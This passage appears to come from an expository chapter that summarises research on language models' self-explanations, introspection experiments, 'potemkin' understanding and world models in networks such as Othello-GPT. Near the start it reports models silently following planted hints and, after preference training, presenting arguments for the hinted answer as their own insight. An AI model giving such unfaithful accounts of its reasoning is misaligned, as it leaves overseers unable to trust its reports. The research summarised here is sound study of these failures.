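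With complex hints, silent following fell close to the no-hint level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but almost always said so. The natural explanation is that most models can't do the calculation without writing it down. Dhoot and colleagues concede that models may instead be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it.

They then tried five kinds of puzzle as hints, and the models usually wrote out their working even when they could have solved the puzzle without doing so. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, decoded hints based on long multiplication almost as well without written reasoning. Models seem to learn to show their working in training, and training can also weaken this tendency. Dhoot and colleagues examined successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model. After training to imitate good answers, it often worked out the right answer, noted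 that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After further training on which of two answers people prefer, it followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also reward faithful self-explanation directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first posted in November 2025. A model had to describe what sort of text activates a given feature, predict how its output would change if researchers patched in activity from another sentence, and predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. The researchers found the correct answers by experiment and trained the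 model to state them in words. They also trained a different model to answer the same questions about the first one, to check whether any capable model could learn to do it. The table shows how often each model's account of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was completely right.

| Model giving the explanation | Effect of patching | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
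| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

So a model can learn to describe some of its own workings, and it has an advantage over an outsider, but that advantage may not come from introspection. To predict what it would have answered without the hint, a model could ignore the hint and answer the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises this possibility about an earlier experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could.

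A model's close relatives can also explain it as well as it explains itself. When Li and colleagues asked for descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and two related models scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar activity. Even the "self-explaining" models were describing themselves as they had been before the extra training.

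Faithful reports sometimes appear without any training in self-explanation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model only to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Each character had hidden preferences about five attributes, such as price and noise. Partway through training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (correlation 0.82), but its descriptions of the preferences hardly matched its own choices (0.25). Later, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

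The researchers then built 32 faithful and 32 unfaithful models from these two stages. In the unfaithful models, the newly learned preferences affected choices most at layer 49 but descriptions most at layer 38. In the faithful ones, both effects peaked at layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. In support of this, a smaller model that couldn't describe its preferences got markedly better at it when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. These results come from one narrow task, but they show how a network can use information well and still be unable to report it.

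### Can a model detect a change in its own activity?

Introspection usually means more than correct self-description. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires the report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to be something the model couldn't have inferred by reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output a word whose representation happens to be active.

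Lindsey tested this by recording a model's internal activity as it processed a concept, adding that pattern to its activity in an unrelated conversation, and asking whether it detected an injected thought. When Lindsey added the pattern for text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the pattern. Even at the best layer and strength for the injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

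Models are better at detecting an injected concept than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models. Neither model raised a false alarm in 80 runs without an injection. One of them, a Qwen model, detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%, each measured at the layer where it did best. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

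When models report that their activity has been tampered with, they may be detecting anything unusual rather than a change in their inner states specifically. Singh and colleagues pushed four open models towards a concept using only the wording of the prompt, and the models often still reported tampering.

Whether a model reports an injection also depends on how developers trained it to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to the injection and suppress the features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore keep it from reporting some of what it can detect.

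Other models failed to report such changes. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, they did no better than guessing. Yet a probe detected the change in two of the models with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the information was there. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reported similar results with injected "pain" states, which altered behaviour but produced almost no reports beyond those in control runs.

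Some tests are much easier. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B got 89.6% right, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but only 37.7% when they made the change at a slightly later layer. A simple probe could find the altered sentence early in pretraining, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% of the time before training began. Evidently, a network can carry a strong trace of a disturbance without any special ability to inspect itself.

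These experiments show that some models have narrow and unreliable access to their own states. However, the experiments all involve artificial disturbances, and detecting a disturbance is very different from a model knowing why it gave an ordinary answer.

### People's reasons for their choices

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't tell what has influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general ideas about why anyone does anything, much as an outsider would.

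Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments compared groups that had been treated differently, and no participant could observe that comparison. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may even have been right about their reasons. If they looked from left to right and came to think that the last pair was the best made, its apparent quality was their reason, and position affected them only indirectly. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon accepted that people can be wrong about past influences, but argued that they accurately report what they are attending to at the time, especially when they think aloud.

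In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected photograph showed, such as earrings.

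The choice didn't matter much to anyone, though, and some people may have noticed the swap but been too polite to say so. They were also looking at the wrong photograph while they answered, so they may have been describing it rather than failing to remember their reasons. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

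The most extreme cases are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, and he explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

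Such patients are few, and years of epilepsy may have changed their brains. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two patients who could respond to things shown on either side, with either hand or in words, so the halves of the brain may be less isolated than the classic account suggests. And the fact that these patients invented explanations doesn't show how often people do so when the two halves are still connected.

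The split-brain patient still resembles Atkinson's unfaithful models, because in both cases whatever produced the explanation apparently had no access to what produced the choice. The hint experiments are less like the human ones. A shopper may never have noticed the position of the stockings, but a model still has access to the hint in its text. Lost evidence therefore can't explain why the model doesn't mention the hint, though it may have learned that an explanation should defend an answer rather than describe where it came from.

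### What an unfaithful explanation counts against

If a model misreports how it reached an answer, that counts against its self-knowledge, but not necessarily against its understanding of the subject. Atkinson's model made good choices for its characters long before it could describe what it was doing. Alison Hills holds that someone who understands the seasons must be able to explain them, but this means explaining the Earth and the Sun, not the student's own thinking. When Claude said it had carried the 1, it misdescribed its own computation but gave a correct account of addition. Whether a model that can explain a concept correctly can also use it is a separate question.

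The cosine case is worse because the false account hid the model's inability to work out the answer. A student who copies an answer from the back of the book and fills in the steps afterwards may understand nothing, however good the steps look. The false account didn't cause the inability, but it makes the written steps useless as evidence of what the model can do. To find out whether the model can solve such a problem, you would have to give it a new one without suggesting the answer.

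Poor self-knowledge can also limit understanding. Someone who knows they guessed has a reason to check, and someone who notices they relied on a shortcut can try a better method. A model that claims to have used a calculator when it didn't adds a false reason for confidence to the text it will use for its next step.

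## Can a model explain a concept correctly and still fail to use it?

In an ABAB poem, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained this correctly. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise the mistake.

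Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The model answers the defining questions about a concept correctly but then misuses the concept in a way that no person who understood it would. Unlike Claude's claim to have carried the 1, which was a false account of its own working, GPT-4o's explanation of rhyme was true, but it may not have been evidence that GPT-4o understood rhyme.

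### Why a short exam can be enough for people

A teacher can't test every possible use of a concept, but according to Mancoridis and colleagues, a short exam works because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. The researchers call the smallest set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding a keystone.

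In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if no smaller set would do and

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

Here is a toy version with four poems, each represented by the last words of its lines. Suppose people misread "ABAB" in only two ways. Some think neighbouring lines should rhyme, and others think only the second and fourth lines need to. The last column shows a misreading that no person would have.

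| Is this an ABAB poem? | Correct answer | "Neighbouring lines rhyme" | "Only lines 2 and 4 need to rhyme" | "Correct, except in poems about the sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. day, night, say, light | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. day, say, night, light | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3. day, night, sun, light | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4. wave, sea, cave, free | Yes | No | Yes | No |

People who think neighbouring lines rhyme get poem 1 wrong, and people who ignore the first and third lines get poem 3 wrong. A person who gets both right must have the correct interpretation, so those two poems are a keystone. But a model with the strange misreading would also get both right, and then fail on poem 4. Adding poem 4 to the exam would catch that model, but not one that goes wrong only with poems about horses.

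Four yes-or-no questions allow 2⁴ = 16 interpretations of a concept, and two correct answers still leave four of them. With one such question about each of 100 poems, ten correct answers would leave 2⁹⁰. The exam works for people only because we already know roughly what mistakes people make.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This is correct, but a weaker condition is also enough, because the exam only has to detect the misunderstandings models are prone to. The argument therefore doesn't show that a model's correct answers are worthless as evidence of understanding. Whether they are depends on which mistakes models make.

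The experiments also relied on the assumption that people who can define a concept understand it. The only keystone question was to define the concept, but students often memorise definitions they don't understand.

### Thirty-two concepts

The first experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

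- **Classifying:** The models decided whether an example fitted the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions too recent to be in the models' training data, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory ones. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the researchers took the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer.
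- **Generating:** The models produced an example under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** The models changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a section missing.

The table shows how often each model was wrong about concepts it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
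|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall figure of 0.55 for classifying, which is twice the real error rate. They doubled the rate so that a model that guessed, and was therefore wrong half the time, would score 1. Critics say this inflates the result. The paper explains the doubling, but a reader who mistakes 0.55 for an error rate will think the models did worse than guessing. The figures in the other two columns are not doubled.

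A more serious problem is that some of the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. One task was to invent a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on this task. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but no model failed more than 27% of those about psychological biases, where the constraints were looser.

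For the biases, by contrast, the right answer was often debatable. The models disagreed with the psychologists about 31% to 41% of the time when classifying the Reddit posts. Some of these disagreements may have been about the person who wrote the post rather than the meaning of a term like "catastrophizing".

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. This only modestly improved their predictions of which concepts a model had understood. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row only 35% of the time.

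These problems make the exact rates doubtful, but they don't account for the whole result. Most people who could define a slant rhyme (a near rhyme such as "shape" and "keep") would need little help to recognise one. But on literary techniques, the models misclassified between 20% and 33% of the examples.

### Checking a model against itself

A model could misuse a concept consistently, like a person who always puts eight syllables in the middle line of a haiku. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then asked each model whether each text it had written was an example of the concept.

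With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.5%. Among the three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, the rate was 8% for o1-mini, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. The other four models were all below 10%, so severe incoherence was a problem with two of the nine models rather than with language models in general.

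It is easier to be consistent about examples you chose yourself, though. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent about its own examples but misclassified 23.5% of those that people supplied.

In the second experiment, the models graded their own work instead of relying on human graders. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For each question it got right, it wrote and answered five related questions, then wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. When the models graded both versions, they marked their original answer wrong or the altered one right 31% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 18%, while o3-mini had a rate of 33% despite its consistency in the earlier test.

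In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins because a grader can also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But the true rate could be even lower, because the test also counts disagreements that don't come from misunderstanding the concept. A grader can understand a subject well and still miss a subtle error, and a model that was asked to plant an error may have failed to do so.

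### People who know the definition

The potemkin paper gives no scores for people, only selected examples of mistakes that people typically wouldn't make. Research on mathematics students provides a rough comparison. In *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, Alcock and Simpson tested 132 first-year students at a leading British university four weeks after they had been taught the formal definition of an increasing sequence. Under that definition, a sequence is increasing if no term is smaller than the one before it, so 3, 3, 3, … counts as both increasing and decreasing.

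The students classified 15 sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither, and got an average of 11.8 right. Those who had just studied the definition did no better than average, getting about 21% wrong. Students who gave better definitions or explanations tended to classify better, but the correlation was only 0.34. Students who explained the concept first averaged 13.4 right, compared with 10.6 for those who classified first, so explaining a concept may help people use it.

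The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the models' 27.5%. The students chose between four answers instead of two, and the researchers marked them generously, accepting either of two standard definitions. But people can state a definition correctly and still misuse it. Alcock and Simpson also describe a 1989 study in which Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus asked students to decide which graphs showed mathematical functions and then to say what a function is. Some students who gave a correct definition had classified the graphs in ways that contradicted it.

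Human misunderstandings aren't always as orderly as the keystone argument requires, either. In an earlier experiment by Alcock and Simpson, some students who classified sequences with the definitions in front of them gave answers that didn't fit any single rule.

One explanation is that familiar words mislead students. For example, "increasing" suggests that something goes up. The mathematician Michael Ward bet the education researcher Barbara Edwards that students would have less trouble in abstract algebra, where the terms have fewer everyday meanings. Ward lost the bet, as Asghari (2026) recounts in *Surprises from mathematics education research*. He and Edwards interviewed eight students, who had the written definitions in front of them throughout. When the students met coset multiplication, an operation new to them, they replaced it with something they already knew, such as multiplying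 out brackets.

Physics teachers have found much the same thing. In the 1990s Eric Mazur noticed that Harvard students could recite Newton's third law, which says that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, yet many thought a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes back. Mazur also set an exam with a standard circuit calculation and a simple question about which bulbs would get brighter when someone closed a switch. Roughly 40% of the class did much worse on the bulb question than on the calculation.

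Practice in solving problems doesn't necessarily improve people's understanding of the concepts. In 2002 Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak tested 27 Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems. Many still had basic misconceptions about forces, and those who had solved more problems understood the ideas little better than those who had solved fewer.

But the physics students' mistakes do follow a pattern. The wrong answers on the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used test from 1992, are common misconceptions, and students regularly choose them. This supports Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that people misunderstand things in predictable ways. But it counts against their choice of keystone, because students can recite Newton's third law and still have the misconception about the truck.

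People can also use something without being able to explain it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as recipes, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know those.

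This is almost the reverse of a potemkin, since these people could use a zip well. It also suggests why an explanation is better evidence of understanding from a person than from a language model. Someone who doesn't know how a lock works usually gets stuck trying to explain it, while a model may be able to repeat someone else's explanation.

### Newer models and unfamiliar rules

The rates from 2025 are out of date, and the closest later test uses puzzles instead of textbook concepts. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows how a hidden rule changes a few coloured grids, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the puzzles, while the open models Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 solved 63% and 73%.

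The models also had to do five things with each rule: write it as a computer program, sort five examples into valid and invalid, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. They passed all five tasks on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers had made, the figure was 1–8%.

Some of this drop is expected, because a solver that passes each task 87% of the time would pass all five only half the time if its failures were independent. To check whether changing tasks added to the failures, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given one task five times. So most of the failures were probably general unreliability, like the inconsistency of the best models on easy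 questions, and only a small part came from the change of task.

A further test of GPT-5.4 on 20 such puzzles comes closest to measuring potemkins in a newer model. Its programs kept working on thousands more grids, so it had stated the rules correctly. But with fresh examples, it failed at least one of the other four tasks about 30% of the time. If those failures were independent and evenly spread, it would have failed each task about 9% of the time. That looks much better than the 2025 rates, but the researchers had selected puzzles GPT-5.4 had already passed once.

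Beger and colleagues put more weight on another result, which they take as direct evidence of something like a potemkin. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. But a correct program and a wrong answer should almost never agree, whoever produced them. The figure shows that the models weren't simply applying their own programs, but not how often they failed to.

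Stating the rule was also harder for these models than most of the other tasks, whereas the models in the 2025 study defined nearly everything correctly. On the new puzzles, these models' programs were right only 6–25% of the time. This is probably because the internet has many definitions of a haiku, but nobody had written down the rules of these puzzles.

These results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. The researchers also have no human scores for the five tasks. For each new puzzle, they checked only that at least one colleague who hadn't designed it could solve it in the ordinary way.

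The strongest models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers given by people. On the new puzzles, all five models accepted between 47% and 71% of these answers, a far higher share than for most kinds of computer-made error. This may mean that models are prone to the same mistakes as people, which would make exams designed for people more useful for testing models. But the human mistakes may also be subtler than the computer-made ones.

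### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also use a rule successfully but explain it badly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gave three reasoning models 480 simpler puzzles and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers, solved 75.6%, compared with 73% for people, who saw them as pictures.

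However, in about 27% of o3's correct answers, the rule it gave was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common colours, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second, which happened to be the right answer.

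When the models received the puzzles as pictures, the pattern reversed. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Many of these failures probably came from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding the rule, since the models often misjudged the size of the grid.

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A bad rhyme is a failure of performance that may or may not reflect a lack of competence. GPT-4o apparently recognised that its word didn't rhyme, so it had at least some of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it while writing.

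If that is the problem, letting a model reason before it answers should help, and sometimes it does. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models could judge proposed answers with how well they could list all the acceptable ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 did 26 percentage points worse at listing than at judging on one type of task, and Claude Opus 4.8 did 8 points worse. With reasoning on, the gap closed for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed for Claude.

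Reasoning doesn't always remove the gap between explaining a concept and using it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models in a simulated market where competing businesses choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 27% of 135 cases but carried it out in only one. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, described it about as often and carried it out in about 15% of cases.

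### When a correct explanation is good evidence

A correct explanation is evidence of understanding only if it would be less likely without understanding. Suppose 90% of students who understand the seasons can explain them correctly, compared with only 10% of those who don't. If you initially think a student has a 50% chance of understanding the seasons, a correct explanation should raise your estimate to 90%.

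Now suppose that a model can correctly define 97% of the concepts it understands and 92% of those it doesn't. A correct definition should then raise your confidence that it understands the concept from 50% to only 51%. These numbers are invented, but the 2025 models were probably closer to this second case, since they defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly and still often misused them. A textbook definition from a language model is therefore very weak evidence that it understands the concept.

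An explanation is much better evidence of understanding when the model couldn't have copied it. Nobody had published the rules of the 50 new ARC puzzles, so a model that stated one correctly must have worked it out. You can run a similar test in ordinary conversation by inventing a rhyme scheme and asking the model to explain why a particular poem breaks it.

You can test a model's grasp of a familiar concept by asking new questions that its explanation should help to answer. A model that explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis should be able to work out how they would change if the tilt were only 10°. The questions have to be unusual, because a model may have seen the standard follow-up questions as often as the explanation itself. A few correct answers don't rule out strange misunderstandings, as the toy exam shows, but correct answers to many varied questions make it much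 more likely that the model grasps the concept in general than that it misunderstands it and happened to get them all right.

The model should also be able to use the concept as it explained it. If it can't, the pattern of mistakes helps show why. Mistakes that all follow the same wrong rule suggest a misunderstanding like the physics students'. Scattered mistakes that become rarer when the model has time to check its work suggest that it understands the concept but applies it unreliably. If the mistakes persist even with time to check and clear input, on tasks that are easy for people who know the concept, the model was probably repeating an explanation from other people without understanding it.

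## Do networks learn how the world works, or only how to predict it?

Networks do both, and a single network can sometimes do both. Accurate predictions often aren't enough to tell which it is doing. A network may predict well because it has a world model, an internal representation of the state or workings of whatever produced its data. It may also have learned many local rules that each work only in familiar cases.

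*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a case where even perfect predictions can't show whether a network has learned the right law. An object circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as with a stretched spring. At a distance of 1, both laws give a pull of 1, so they predict exactly the same circle, and a longer recording of it wouldn't help to tell them apart. Their predictions differ if the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, where gravity pulls with a strength of ¼ and the spring with a strength of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the object is 1.98 from the centre under gravity and 1.84 under the spring law.

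A program can even pass an easy test with no model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

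### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best evidence that a network can build a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with the same design as a language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, only had to predict the next move. It received each game as a list of squares, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that C4 was next to B4, or that discs changed colour.

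After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Simple probes, which only add up weighted activities, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A more complicated probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that simple probes couldn't read accurately.

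Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the form was in fact simple. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", a simple probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. This suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so one set of rules about "mine" and "yours" covers every move. The result also shows that researchers can easily think a representation is disorderly when it is only unfamiliar.

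A probe can't show that the network uses the board, so Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's favoured moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it favoured and legal ones it missed. Without the change to its activity, it would have averaged 2.68 mistakes against the same altered board. Nanda and colleagues later got a similar result just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity.

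The change also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing result, because rules about which moves tend to follow others wouldn't cover these boards.

The network relies less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game. From about move 30 of 60, it often works out the legal moves before the layer where the whole board can first be read. By then few squares are empty and more of them are legal, so a cruder rule may be good enough. But the board still matters. When Nanda and colleagues edited it in the second half of games, mistakes fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently combines shortcuts with its representation of the board.

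Other researchers later examined how Othello-GPT works out the board, and their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. So a collection of local rules can also be a world model. The rules may be as fractured as any in the earlier chapters on inner organisation, but together they produce a representation of the board that is nearly always right and that the network uses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the result isn't limited to one network.

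Othello networks did less well on a different test. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave them small new tasks to see whether they would generalise based on the state of the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. One network had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves. When the researchers trained it to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left those moves unchanged.

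But the same study contains evidence that the networks had learned more than a list of legal moves. One new task was to tell which colour had more discs, and the legal moves don't reveal that. A network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design trained from scratch.

### The taxi with an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned the journeys into lists of directions, such as north, then east, and trained networks to predict the next turn. The networks received the start and destination of each journey but no map. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

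Almost all the networks' turns were legal, and a network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of places. The researchers then sampled thousands of routes from another network that had been trained on random routes, and tried to draw a map consistent with them. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

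The problem showed up in practice when the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the turns with random legal ones, and the shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings still completed 74% of its journeys even when they replaced three-quarters of the turns.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map, but this now looks wrong for the network trained on wanderings. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a distinct pattern of activity inside that network for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the activity that the taxi was there. They could also predict from the activity which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy.

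The network also used this map. In 200 trials, the researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of trials, the network then chose the turn that would complete the journey from that intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

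Beckmann and colleagues found that the network produced an impossible map because it sometimes loses track of where it is. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long, unusual journeys the pattern for the true position gets weaker, so another can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The test journeys were much longer than those in training, with the destination typically 32 moves away instead of 9. These mistakes are systematic, which may be why adding random errors to correct routes didn't reproduce the strange map.

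To test this explanation, the researchers kept strengthening the correct position during each journey. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a test with deliberately awkward detours, success rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so the network probably has other problems besides losing track of its position.

The original conclusion holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other. Both could track the direction of the destination but had learned little of the map. The network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps. This makes sense, because a driver who always takes the shortest route doesn't need to know what happens after a wrong turn. All three networks learned by backpropagation, and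 the difference between their maps came mainly from the journeys they trained on.

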